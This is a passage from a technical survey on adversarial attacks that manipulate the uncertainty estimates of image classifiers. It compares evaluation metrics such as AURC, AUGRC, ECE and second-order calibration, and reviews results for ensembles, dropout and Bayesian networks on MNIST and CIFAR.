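$$\mathrm{US}(x) = H(x + \delta^{\uparrow}) - H(x + \delta^{\downarrow})$$

Here $\delta^{\uparrow}$ is the perturbation from an under-confidence attack and $\delta^{\downarrow}$ is the one from an over-confidence attack. If the prediction for a digit has an entropy of 0.20 nats, and the attacks can lower it to 0.05 or raise it to 0.60, the span is 0.55. The mean uncertainty span (MUS) is the average span over the test images. A variant averages the squared spans, which gives more weight to images whose entropy an attacker can change a lot. For example, a classifier with a span of 0.5 on every image has the same MUS as one with a span of 1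 on half the images and 0 on the rest, but the average squared span is 0.25 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

The span is useful because it contains every entropy value that an attack with the same budget can produce, whatever the attacker's goal. However, testers estimate the span by running attacks, and weak attacks underestimate it, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

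A classifier that reports the same entropy for every image has a span of zero, so a small span also doesn't mean that the uncertainty estimates are good. A large span doesn't always matter in practice either. If a system rejects images whose entropy exceeds 0.5, an attacker can change its decision about the digit above, whose range is 0.05 to 0.60. A digit with a range of 0.6 to 1.5 has a wider span, but the system always rejects it.

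An attack that turned all of an ensemble's AU into EU would leave this entropy unchanged, so the span would not reveal the attack. The same formula works with AU or EU in place of $H$, so a test of the split between them should include a span for each.

### Whether errors still have higher uncertainty

Selective classification depends only on the order of the uncertainty values, not on their size. Five metrics describe how well this order separates errors from right answers:

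- **Error AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right answer, with ties counting as half. A random score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.
- **AUC-PR** is the area under the precision–recall curve. If right answers are the positives, precision is the share of accepted predictions that are right, and recall is the share of all right answers that the system accepts.
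- **AURC** (area under the risk–coverage curve) uses the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted predictions. It averages this risk over all levels of coverage, the share of images accepted.
- **AUGRC** (area under the generalized risk–coverage curve) does the same with the generalized risk, which is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of *all* images, including rejected ones.
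- **Coverage at fixed risk** is the largest share of images the system can accept while keeping the selective risk within a limit, such as 5%.

Lower is better for AURC and AUGRC, and higher is better for the others. The ten predictions give these values:

| | Before | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Error AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUC-PR, right answers as positives | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
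| AUC-PR, errors as positives | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| AURC | 0.086 | 0.218 | 0.272 |
| AUGRC | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Coverage at 5% risk | 50% | 30% | 10% |

Before the attack, the 8 right answers and 2 errors form 16 pairs, and the error has the lower confidence in 12 of them. After either attack, the error has the lower confidence in 18 of 24 pairs. AUROC is therefore 0.75 throughout, which correctly describes the ranking but doesn't reflect the extra errors.

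A label attack can raise AUROC while lowering accuracy, because it changes which images count as errors. Suppose an attack made the labels at ranks 7, 8 and 10 wrong, as well as the two original errors. The five most confident labels would be right and the other five wrong, so AUROC would rise to 1 while accuracy fell to 0.5. AUROC is undefined at an accuracy of zero, which undefended classifiers can reach at the usual budgets, because there are no right labels to compare with the wrong ones.

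### Why AUC-PR changes with accuracy

Both attacks appear to damage the ranking in the table's AUC-PR row that treats correct answers as positives, and to improve it in the row that treats errors as positives, although AUROC does not change.

This is because AUC-PR has no fixed chance level. A random score is unrelated to whether a prediction is correct, so the predictions accepted at any threshold contain the same proportion of correct ones as the whole test set. Precision therefore equals the share of positives at every level of recall, and so does the area under the curve, although its expected value is slightly higher in a very small test set. When correct predictions are the positives, chance level equals the accuracy, so it fell from 0.8 to 0.6 in the example. It rose from 0.2 to 0.4 when errors were the positives.

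If correct predictions are the positive class and a label attack reduces accuracy from 95% to 30%, a random score's AUC-PR falls from 0.95 to 0.30, even though its ranking is as uninformative as before. A paper that reports such a drop as damage to the uncertainty estimate may mostly be reporting the loss of accuracy again. To tell the two apart, readers need to know the accuracy under attack and which class counts as positive.

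### AURC and a few confident errors

Attacks A and B have the same accuracy and AUROC, but B has a much higher AURC because of its error at rank 2. That error makes the selective risk 50% when the system accepts only two predictions, and it also raises the risk at every higher coverage.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, worked out how much each error contributes. With $N$ predictions, an error at rank $t$ adds

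$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t}^{N} \frac{1}{k}$$

to AURC. In a test set of 10,000 images, an error at rank 1 therefore counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking. In AUGRC it counts only twice as much.

Traub and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10 where this changed the result. They compared the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout with DeepGamblers, which learns a separate score for withholding an answer. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and a better ranking, but dropout had the better AURC because four of DeepGamblers' 446 errors were among its most confident 27% of predictions. The most confident errors of both methods were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so AURC can exaggerate the effect of label errors in CIFAR-10's test set. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

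AURC also rises with the error rate, however good the ranking is. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) corrects for this with a relative AURC, which is 0 for the best possible ranking and 1 for a random one:

$$\frac{\mathrm{AURC} - \mathrm{AURC}_{\text{best}}}{\mathrm{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \mathrm{AURC}_{\text{best}}}$$

In the example, the corrected AURC is 0.32 before the attacks, 0.37 after attack A and 0.55 after attack B. The correction removes most of the difference between the clean predictions and attack A. It cannot remove the difference between A and B, because it only rescales AURC and does not change the relative weights of the errors.

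### The AUGRC identity

AUGRC depends on only two numbers, the accuracy and the error AUROC. To see why, pick two test images at random and use the first one's confidence as the acceptance threshold. Picking thresholds this way makes every level of coverage equally likely, so AUGRC is the probability that the second image has a wrong label and a higher confidence than the first. There are two ways this can happen:

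1. Both labels are wrong, which has probability $(1-\mathrm{acc})^2$. By symmetry, the second image is the more confident one half the time.
2. The first label is right and the second is wrong, which has probability $\mathrm{acc}\,(1-\mathrm{acc})$. The error is the more confident of the two with probability $1-\mathrm{AUROC}$, by the definition of AUROC.

Adding the two gives the identity that Traub and colleagues derived with integrals:

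$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\cdot \mathrm{acc}\,(1-\mathrm{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{acc})^2$$

Before the attack, the example gives 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.06. After either attack, it gives 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.14. AUROC is the same before and after, so the whole increase comes from the drop in accuracy.

On real classifiers, the effect can be much larger. If the ranking stays perfect, a drop in accuracy from 95% to 50% raises AUGRC a hundredfold, from 0.00125 to 0.125. At zero accuracy, AUGRC is 0.5 regardless of the uncertainty estimates. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* uses AUGRC as its main uncertainty metric, and for one of its adversarially trained networks, the accuracy term makes up about 95% of the AUGRC value under AutoAttack.

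Traub and colleagues want AUGRC to include accuracy, because a system can avoid accepted errors either by making fewer errors or by rejecting more of them, and AUGRC improves with either. But a test of uncertainty under attack should also report accuracy and AUROC, so readers can see which one changed.

If an attack leaves every predicted label unchanged, accuracy stays constant and AUGRC changes only through AUROC. These changes are small in absolute terms. At 95% accuracy, an attack that completely reverses a perfect ranking raises AUGRC by 0.0475, on a scale that goes up to 0.5.

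### Thresholds and ties

A deployed system uses one threshold, and the area under a curve can obscure performance at that threshold. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a rejection policy that is best when the system accepts 50–70% of cases but worse at 80%. This policy has the better area, but it would be the wrong choice for a system that must accept 80%. Coverage at 5% risk, by contrast, depends on a single point and can vary widely when there are few errors. In the example, attack B cuts it to 10% because of one image.

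An over-confidence attack can create ties in confidence by pushing many probabilities so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1. If the program breaks these ties by the order of the images in the file, AURC depends on that order. *ShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this problem by using the expected risk under a random order within each group of ties.

### Whether the probabilities are still right

A classifier is calibrated if, among the predictions to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, 80% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap over bins of similar confidence:

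$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are their accuracy and average confidence. The signed ECE of *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* leaves out the absolute value, so that negative values mean over-confidence and positive ones mean under-confidence. (The formula printed in the preprint has the opposite sign.)

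Two other metrics need no bins. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, $\sum_k (\bar p_k - y_k)^2$, and the log loss is $-\ln \bar p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Both are averaged over the test images, and both have their lowest expected value when the predicted probabilities equal the true class probabilities.

With two bins, one on each side of a confidence of 0.9, the example gives:

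| | Before | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ECE | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Signed ECE | −0.04 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Log loss | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The Brier score makes attack A look worse, whereas the log loss makes B look slightly worse because it penalizes confident errors more heavily. A wrong label with a confidence of 0.98 has a log loss of 3.91, compared with 0.80 for one with a confidence of 0.55, and the loss grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1. *ShiftGuard* clips probabilities at $10^{-15}$, which limits the loss for one image to 34.5. When a strong attack leaves many true classes with almost no probability, the average log loss can depend heavily on the clipping threshold.

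ECE has the opposite problem because it can be excellent for a useless estimate. A classifier that is 80% accurate and gives every image a confidence of 0.8 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify wrong predictions. ECE also depends on the bins. With a single bin, the clean predictions in the example would have an ECE of 0.04 instead of 0.08, because under-confidence in the upper half partly cancels over-confidence in the lower half.

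In the signed ECE, overconfidence in some bins always offsets underconfidence in others. If $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is the average confidence in the bin, the weighted sum equals the overall accuracy minus the overall average confidence, however the bins are chosen. The signed ECE can show whether an attack pushes a classifier toward overconfidence or underconfidence, but a value near zero doesn't show that the classifier is calibrated.

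A change in ECE also does not always indicate damage. Raising the confidence of an under-confident network can improve its calibration, as it did for the ViT that Obadinma and colleagues attacked.

### Whether unfamiliar images still stand out

Out-of-distribution (OOD) AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar image. FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% recall) is the share of OOD images that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, so lower values are better.

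Unlike AUROC and FPR95, AUC-PR depends on how many images of each kind the test contains, because its chance level is the proportion of positives. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* combines 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 OOD images, so chance level is 0.91 with familiar images as positives and 0.09 with OOD images as positives. For one of its networks, an over-confidence attack on images from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes reduced AUC-PR only from 0.977 to 0.951 with familiar images as positives, which makes the attack look weak. With OOD images as positives, AUC-PR fell from 0.296 to 0.116. AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.642, and FPR95 rose from 59% to 78%.

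Metrics that don't depend on the group sizes also have a drawback. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) warns that a low false positive rate can still mean many false alarms when one group is far larger than the other. If a system receives 9,900 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones and rejects 5% of the familiar ones, it wrongly rejects 495 images. Even if it catches every unfamiliar image, about five out of six rejected images are familiar.

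Results also depend on which group the attacker may change. The test above perturbed only the OOD images. An attacker who could also raise the uncertainty of familiar images would further narrow the gap between the two groups, so results from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

Real systems have to reject both misclassified and unfamiliar images. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to test sets that contain both, and uses two scores with a threshold for each. It picks the best pair of thresholds at every level of coverage, so the result is an optimistic bound. This would be too optimistic for a test with attacks, because a defender has to set the thresholds before seeing the attacked images.

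According to *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), training that improves calibration on familiar images often makes OOD detection worse.

### OOD detection as a proxy for EU

Wang and colleagues say that OOD tests are popular because there is no true value of EU to compare an estimate with. Hofman and colleagues reason that an image from a source absent from the classifier's training data is the clearest case of ignorance, so its EU should be higher than that of a familiar image. The test is easy to run and needs no additional labels. A classifier whose EU is lower for photographs of house numbers than for its own test images clearly has a problem.

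A high OOD AUROC doesn't show that a classifier estimates EU well, since it can come from a score that has nothing to do with EU. For example, the softmax network that outscored an evidential one in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues has no second-order distribution. A classifier may also have learned little about some images of a familiar class, such as frogs photographed from below. It should report high EU for them, but doing so would lower its OOD AUROC.

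*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) argues that being out-of-distribution (OOD) and having high epistemic uncertainty (EU) are separate phenomena that need not be correlated. It therefore leaves OOD detection out of its evaluation of EU and reports those results only as an extra. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) gives some evidence that the choice of task matters. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, mutual information was the best of three EU measures at detecting OOD images, but in selective prediction the best was the measure built from the same loss as the task. If both tasks measured the same quality of EU estimates, one would expect the same measure to do best in each.

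The proxy seems acceptable for a narrow claim, such as "this attack makes house numbers pass as CIFAR-10 images", but it is much weaker evidence that an attack has corrupted a classifier's estimate of its epistemic uncertainty.

### Comparing AU with human labels

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) can be compared directly with human uncertainty, at least on CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-10H provides human answers for the test images. The metric can be the difference between the classifier's AU and the entropy of the human answers, or the divergence between the two distributions. Suppose the human answers for an image have an entropy of 0.52 nats, and an attack lowers the classifier's AU from 0.50 to 0.10. The error grows from 0.02 to 0.42. An attack that instead raised AU from 0.10 to 0.52 would shift it by about as much, but would reduce the error from 0.42 to 0.

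Calibration metrics test AU less directly. For a single softmax network, all the reported uncertainty is AU, so a high ECE means that AU is wrong on average. For an ensemble, ECE tests only the averaged prediction, and therefore total uncertainty, so it doesn't show how much of the total is AU and how much is EU.

### Second-order calibration

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends calibration to the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The paper illustrates the problem with X-rays, but it also arises with digits. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 images a probability of one half for 4 and one half for 9. If every image is truly ambiguous, the uncertainty is purely aleatoric. If half are clear 4s and half are clear 9s, but the classifier cannot tell them apart, it is purely epistemic. With one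 label per image, both cases produce about 500 of each label, so no metric that uses only these labels and predictions can distinguish them.

A second, independent label for each image solves the problem. The two labels agree half the time on ambiguous images and always on clear ones.

Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, turn this into an error measure for two classes. The classifier reports an average probability $m$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, such as the variance between ensemble members. Take all the images that receive the same $m$ and $\sigma^2$, and let $\eta_1$ be the average of their true probabilities and $\eta_2$ the average of the squares. The classifier is second-order calibrated if $\eta_1 = m$ and the true probabilities have variance $\sigma^2$, which means that $\eta_2 = m^2 + \sigma^2$. The error adds up the two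 departures, averaged over all images:

$$\mathrm{CE}_2 = \mathbb{E}\,|\eta_1 - m| + \mathbb{E}\,|\eta_2 - (m^2 + \sigma^2)|$$

The true probabilities are unknown, but $\eta_2$ is also the probability that both labels of an image belong to the first class, so a tester can estimate it by counting such images. It is 0.25 for the ambiguous digits and 0.5 for the clear ones. Since $m^2$ is 0.25 in both cases, the correct variance is 0 for the ambiguous digits and 0.25 for the clear ones.

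This makes the metric sensitive to an attack that leaves the others unchanged. Suppose an ensemble correctly gives a variance of 0.25 for the clear digits, because half its members predict 4 with certainty and half predict 9 with certainty. An attack then makes every member give each of the two digits a probability of one half. The average prediction stays the same, so total uncertainty, ECE, the Brier score and the log loss do not change. But all the EU has become AU, and $\mathrm{CE}_2$ rises from 0 to 0.25.

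Ahdritz and colleagues proved that if the predicted distribution matches the true one in every such group, the classifier's AU equals the average real AU over the group. The guarantee does not extend to single images. Two labels per image are enough for the Brier decomposition.

Ciosek and colleagues also show why the size of the variances matters as well as their ranking. They simulated a clinic that refers borderline patients to a panel of specialists if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The classifier ranked the patients correctly, but its variances were too small, so at a realistic cost the clinic no longer referred any of the patients who would have benefited. In another simulation, an undertrained ensemble's variance had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true variance. Recalibrating it with 20,000 doubly labelled examples raised the correlation to 0.74 and cut $\mathrm{CE}_2$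 from 0.37 to 0.04.

Hoarau proposes a similar-sounding metric, the expected epistemic calibration error (EECE), which needs only one label per image. It compares the reported variance with the average squared error of the members' predictions $\phi$ around the observed frequency $q$. But for any set of predictions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,(q-\phi)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\phi) + (q - m)^2,$$

so subtracting the variance leaves only $(q-m)^2$, the squared error of the average prediction. If $q$ is 0.5, two members that predict 0.4 and 0.6 have an error of zero, and so do two that predict 0 and 1, although the second pair has 25 times the variance. The metric is stricter than ordinary calibration because it groups images by all the members' predictions and not just by their average. However, it doesn't test whether the amount of disagreement is right, and the argument of Ahdritz and colleagues implies that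 no metric based on single labels could.

$\mathrm{CE}_2$ is still a proxy for EU. It measures how much the true probabilities vary among images that the classifier treats alike, which is only one form of ignorance. It also doesn't apply to OOD images, such as a shoe shown to a digit classifier, because they have no true class probabilities. In adversarial tests, the human labels come from the original images, so the tester must assume people would label the perturbed images the same way.

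### What each metric reflects

The ranking and shift metrics work with any uncertainty measure, so they reflect AU, EU or total uncertainty, depending on which the tester uses.

| Metric | Component it reflects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | The measure used | Opposite changes that cancel, and whether the new values are better or worse |
| Mean uncertainty span | The measure used, normally total uncertainty | Whether the original values were any good |
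| Error AUROC | The measure used | Loss of accuracy, and the size of the values |
| AUC-PR | The measure used, mixed with accuracy | Whether the ranking or the share of positives changed |
| AURC | The measure used, mixed with accuracy | Most errors other than the few most confident ones |
| AUGRC | The measure used, mixed with accuracy | Whether the ranking or the accuracy changed |
| Coverage at fixed risk | The measure used, mixed with accuracy | Behaviour at every other risk limit |
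| ECE | Total uncertainty, which is AU for a single network | Ranking, and opposite errors within a bin |
| Signed ECE | As for ECE | Opposite errors anywhere |
| Brier score and log loss | As for ECE, mixed with accuracy | Which kind of error caused the change |
| Difference from human labels | AU | EU, and careless answers in the human data |
| OOD AUROC | EU, by proxy | Ignorance about familiar classes |
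| FPR95 | EU, by proxy | Ignorance about familiar classes, and every other threshold |
| Second-order calibration error | The split between AU and EU | OOD images, and differences among images with the same prediction |
| EECE | Calibration of the average prediction | Whether the amount of disagreement is right |

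## Results for ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks

Ensembles, dropout networks and Bayesian networks all estimate epistemic uncertainty (EU) from the disagreement between several predictions for the same image. Early studies suggested that attacks would increase this disagreement and could therefore be detected. Later attacks targeted the disagreement directly and removed nearly all of it, often without changing the predicted label.

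### Early studies of detection

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, attacked four Bayesian networks trained on MNIST. One used Monte Carlo dropout, and the other three approximated the posterior with Gaussian distributions over the weights. They used a single FGSM step against the average of 100 sampled predictions. As the perturbation budget grew, accuracy fell quickly and three measures of uncertainty rose: mutual information, the entropy of the predictive distribution, and the variation ratio, which is the share of samples that do not predict the most common class. The same happened with perturbations generated on a separate, ordinary network. They concluded that such measures could be used to build effective detectors.

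This holds at most for an attacker who takes one step and ignores uncertainty. Random Gaussian noise also raised all three measures in much the same way, so high uncertainty could not be used to distinguish an attacked digit from a noisy one. One of the four networks became uncertain even when the perturbations were tiny, but it was also highly confident about meaningless noise with the same pixel statistics as MNIST.

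A year later, Smith and Gal examined why the choice of uncertainty measure matters. They blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels superimposes one digit on the other and produces an image unlike any in the training set. Averaging the digits' codes in an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, gives a plausible digit between the two classes. Entropy was high for both blends, so a detector based on it would raise false alarms on digits that are merely ambiguous. Mutual information peaked for the superimposed digits but stayed roughly level for the plausible ones.

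They also explained why detectors based on variance had worked fairly well. Replacing $\ln p$ with $p - 1$ in the formula for mutual information gives the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes. The replacement is accurate only for probabilities near 1, so variance is a rough substitute for mutual information.

Their main test used photographs of cats and dogs, because many defences that work on MNIST fail on harder images. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet with dropout and made 20 passes per image. The table gives the probability that an adversarial image had higher uncertainty than a clean or noisy one, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 5, where 0.5 is chance:

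| Attack | Labels changed, dropout on | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information, dropout on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 56% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| FGSM repeated in small steps | 90% | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| The same with momentum | 92% | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Under the repeated attacks, adversarial images nearly always had lower entropy than ordinary ones. A detector that flagged unusually *low* entropy would have scored 0.93 against the second attack, compared with 0.73 for mutual information, although an attacker could evade it by stopping sooner. Against one-step FGSM, which had looked easy to detect on MNIST, mutual information did little better than chance. When Smith and Gal counted only the FGSM images whose labels had changed, mutual information scored 0.497.

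They concluded that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but in their own results more labels changed with dropout on than with it off, for all three attacks at both budgets they tried. For example, the repeated attack at a budget of 5 changed 90% of labels with dropout on and 76% with it off.

Their explanation for dropout's weakness has held up better. They mapped a dropout network's uncertainty over the autoencoder's codes and found "holes", regions where the network was confident about images that were essentially nonsense. A small ensemble of dropout networks removed some of these holes. They argued that dropout describes only one of the many sets of weights that fit the data, so it misses much of the real uncertainty, and an attacker can search for images where it does. There is now less hope that Bayesian networks in general are inherently resistant to attacks.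 Arce and colleagues cite 2024 work by Feng and colleagues as showing that this resistance is not guaranteed.

### Over-confidence attacks on CIFAR-10

Ledda and colleagues dropped the requirement that the attack change the label. They trained ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers on CIFAR-10. For each size they built an ensemble of five ordinary networks, trained three networks with dropout at rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and added dropout to another network after training. Dropout followed every convolutional and linear layer.

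The attacks used 150 steps of PGD with $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Each step used 30 sampled predictions, and the final measurement used 100. Variance was the measure of epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the average prediction was labelled aleatoric uncertainty, but it measures total uncertainty.

The minimum-variance attack reduces disagreement, and the stabilising attack raises the probability of the class already predicted. Neither attack reduced accuracy. On both kinds of dropout network, the stabilising attack lowered variance and entropy further than the minimum-variance attack, even though its objective does not include variance.

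The auto-target attack pushes the image towards the most likely wrong class, and its results depended on which image the attack program saved. A standard program saves an image once the network mislabels it. Under that rule, uncertainty first rose and then fell as the budget increased. When the program instead saved the image with the lowest uncertainty, uncertainty fell steadily. The attack was still weaker than the stabilising attack at small budgets, and on dropout added after training it was weaker even at 8/255.

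The ensemble and the networks trained with dropout had similar uncertainty before the attacks. At a perturbation size of 8/255, every attack cut the ensemble's variance to about $10^{-6}$, but that of the dropout-trained networks fell only to about $10^{-4}$. When dropout was added after training, the initial variance was higher, which made it harder to reduce to zero.

A second experiment mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not learned. If every answer on a CIFAR-100 image counts as wrong, overall accuracy cannot exceed 40%. With useful uncertainty estimates, rejecting the most uncertain images first removes mostly CIFAR-100 images and raises accuracy on the rest. All the methods did this reasonably well before the attack. Ledda and colleagues then perturbed the CIFAR-100 images, and as the perturbation budget grew, the networks became more certain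 about these than about the CIFAR-10 images. If this reversal is complete, rejecting the most uncertain 40% removes every CIFAR-10 image, and all the remaining answers are wrong. Trained-in dropout held up better against the minimum-variance attack than against the stabilising attack, which completely broke the other methods at 8/255.

Ledda and colleagues also ran the mixed test on DUQ, the distance-based network. Small perturbations quickly made its uncertainty estimates unreliable, but its accuracy did not fall to zero at larger budgets. They suggest that unfamiliar images lie too far from the class centroids for the attack to bring them close. A simpler possible explanation is the attack's small step size. It took only ten steps of 0.001, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255, even with a budget of 8/255.

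### Are ensembles the least robust?

Ledda and colleagues conclude, with some surprise, that deep ensembles were the least robust method they tested and that dropout tended to be the most robust, though the evidence for this ranking is limited. Gillis and Trappenberg still wrote in 2026 that ensembles set the standard for uncertainty quality. Both claims can be true, since a method that gives good estimates on ordinary images may be easy to attack.

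The hundredfold difference in variance probably matters little, because a system with any practical threshold would treat both methods' predictions as certain. If the variance is summed over classes, $10^{-4}$ means that the members' probabilities typically differ by less than 0.01, and $10^{-6}$ means less than 0.001. If both methods started at a variance of 0.01, the attack would have reduced it by 99% for the dropout network and 99.99% for the ensemble.

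Variance is also a poor measure when every member is nearly certain, as happens after these attacks. Two members that predict (0.999, 0.001) and (0.981, 0.019) have the same variance as two that predict (0.509, 0.491) and (0.491, 0.509), but the mutual information of the first pair is about 30 times higher, at 0.0050 nats compared with 0.00016. A ranking by variance may therefore not match a ranking by mutual information after an attack. The experiment did not measure mutual information.

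The attacker also has different information about the two methods in this comparison. An ensemble has five fixed networks, and the attack is optimised against the same five that later measure the uncertainty. Dropout switches off a new random set of units on every pass, so some of the remaining variance may come from passes that weren't used to optimise the attack. This would also help a deployed dropout system, but the advantage would come from randomness hidden from the attacker, not from a better estimate of model uncertainty. Crafting the perturbation on five networks and measuring disagreement among five others would separate the two effects.

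Ledda and colleagues expect that an ensemble of more than five members would be more robust but would need more computation. Their experiment shows convincingly that a five-member ensemble does not withstand a white-box over-confidence attack on CIFAR-10, but not that ensembles in general are worse than dropout.

### Raising and lowering entropy on MNIST

Ledda and colleagues left under-confidence attacks to future work. Their follow-up, *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, covers only deterministic networks, which don't estimate epistemic uncertainty. Arce and colleagues (2025) attacked in both directions, though on a much easier dataset. They trained a small Bayesian network, with two hidden layers of ten units each, on MNIST by variational inference, then tried to raise its entropy on MNIST digits and lower it on notMNIST letters.

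An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 was enough to make the network nearly useless for telling digits from letters. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a shift of about 0.018 per pixel when spread evenly. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder than raising that of digits, but at the same budget it also nearly erased the difference between the two groups. On an even mixture of digits and letters, keeping only the lowest-entropy images gave high accuracy before the attack. The attack sharply reduced accuracy however many images the system kept.

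Uncertainty was easier to raise than to lower, but this may reflect the images used, because the attacks that raised it and those that lowered it were tested on different kinds of image. Digits start with low entropy, which leaves plenty of room for an increase. Lowering the entropy of ambiguous digits and raising that of letters would show whether the direction of the attack or the kind of image matters. Obadinma and colleagues did find a similar asymmetry in the number of queries their attacks needed on CIFAR-100.

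Arce and colleagues compared an attack on entropy with an attack on the full predictive distribution. Despite its name, the attack on entropy does not optimise entropy when it raises uncertainty. It minimises the squared distance between the predictive distribution $\bar p$ and the uniform distribution over $K$ classes:

$$\sum_k \Big(\bar p_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2 = \sum_k \bar p_k^2 - \frac{1}{K}$$

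This is the same as maximising the total uncertainty of the Brier decomposition. The attack on the full distribution instead minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the uniform distribution from $\bar p$. The two attacks were about equally strong on letters, but the attack on the full distribution was stronger on digits.

Gradient size is a likely reason for this result. When a single softmax network gives one of ten classes a probability of 0.999, the gradient with respect to that class's score is about 0.002 for the squared distance and 0.9 for the divergence. These attacks move in proportion to the gradient, whereas PGD usually uses only its sign. An attack using the squared distance therefore starts very slowly when the prediction is confident, as it is for most MNIST digits. The result is thus better evidence about the optimiser than about whether entropy or the full distribution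 is the weaker point.

The experiment reports only the entropy of the average prediction, so we cannot tell whether the attack changed aleatoric uncertainty (AU), EU or both. A side experiment on linear regression partly addresses this question. With 1,000 training points, the attack could not raise the predicted variance, because nearly all of it was fixed noise. With ten points, the attack succeeded by moving inputs away from the training data. It also succeeded with 1,000 points when the two input variables were strongly correlated, which leaves some directions almost without data. In an image classifier, the noise estimate is not fixed, because the classifier calculates AU from the image, so an attacker can change AU too.

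Arce and colleagues also attacked a deep ensemble with little change to the method, by treating its members as samples from a posterior.

### Larger ensembles and credal models

In theory, larger ensembles can be harder to fool. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies models that reason differently but fit the data about equally well. If an attack fools each model independently, its chance of fooling a majority falls exponentially with the number of models. For instance, an attack with a 30% chance of fooling each model fools a majority 16% of the time in an ensemble of five and 2.6% of the time in an ensemble of 21. A similar bound holds if the failures are only weakly correlated.

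Independence is plausible for a perturbation crafted on one model and passed to the others, but not for the attacks by Ledda and colleagues, which optimise against all the members together. The theorem also concerns the majority label, which an over-confidence attack on ordinary images doesn't need to change, since it only increases confidence in an answer on which the members mostly agree already.

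In tests of *AdROD* (2026), a defence for the object detectors in self-driving cars, attacks succeeded less often as the ensemble grew from 2 members to 30, with little further gain beyond ten. Making the members differ in both their weights and their functions protected much better than either difference alone. The attacks targeted detections, such as those of stop signs, rather than uncertainty, so the results are at best a hint that an uncertainty test would give a better result for an ensemble of ten diverse members than for one of five similar members.

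Most of the recent evidence on credal models, which report a set of probability vectors, comes from non-adversarial images. When Wang and colleagues increased their CreDRO ensemble from 5 to 20 members, its OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 91.4% to 92.5% against CIFAR-100 and from 96.6% to 97.4% against SVHN. They also tested images with blur, noise and similar corruptions, but no adversarial images.

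Some effects of an attack can be worked out from the formulas. Suppose an over-confidence attack on CIFAR-10 leaves four of five members certain of the predicted class, while the fifth gives it 0.95 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. Mutual information is then 0.016 nats, but the credal measure of epistemic uncertainty, upper minus lower entropy, is 0.308. One member that resists the attack keeps the credal measure fairly high, so the attacker has to make every member confident in the same class. The same sensitivity makes an under-confidence attack easier. If all five members are certain of the same class and the attacker moves just one to an even split between that class and another, mutual information rises from 0 to 0.186 nats and the credal measure from 0 to 0.693. Credal models may therefore be harder to make over-confident and easier to make under-confident, but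 this prediction still has to be tested by running both attacks.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compares a random-set network, which assigns belief to sets of classes instead of single ones, with a Bayesian network and an ensemble under FGSM and ten-step PGD. The random-set network was the most accurate under FGSM on CIFAR-10 as the perturbations grew. On MNIST, the Bayesian network was more accurate against small perturbations, but its accuracy dropped steeply as they grew. The comparison reports accuracy, and the attacks targeted labels, so we still don't know how far an attacker could move the random-set network's uncertainty.

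### CIFAR-100 as the training set

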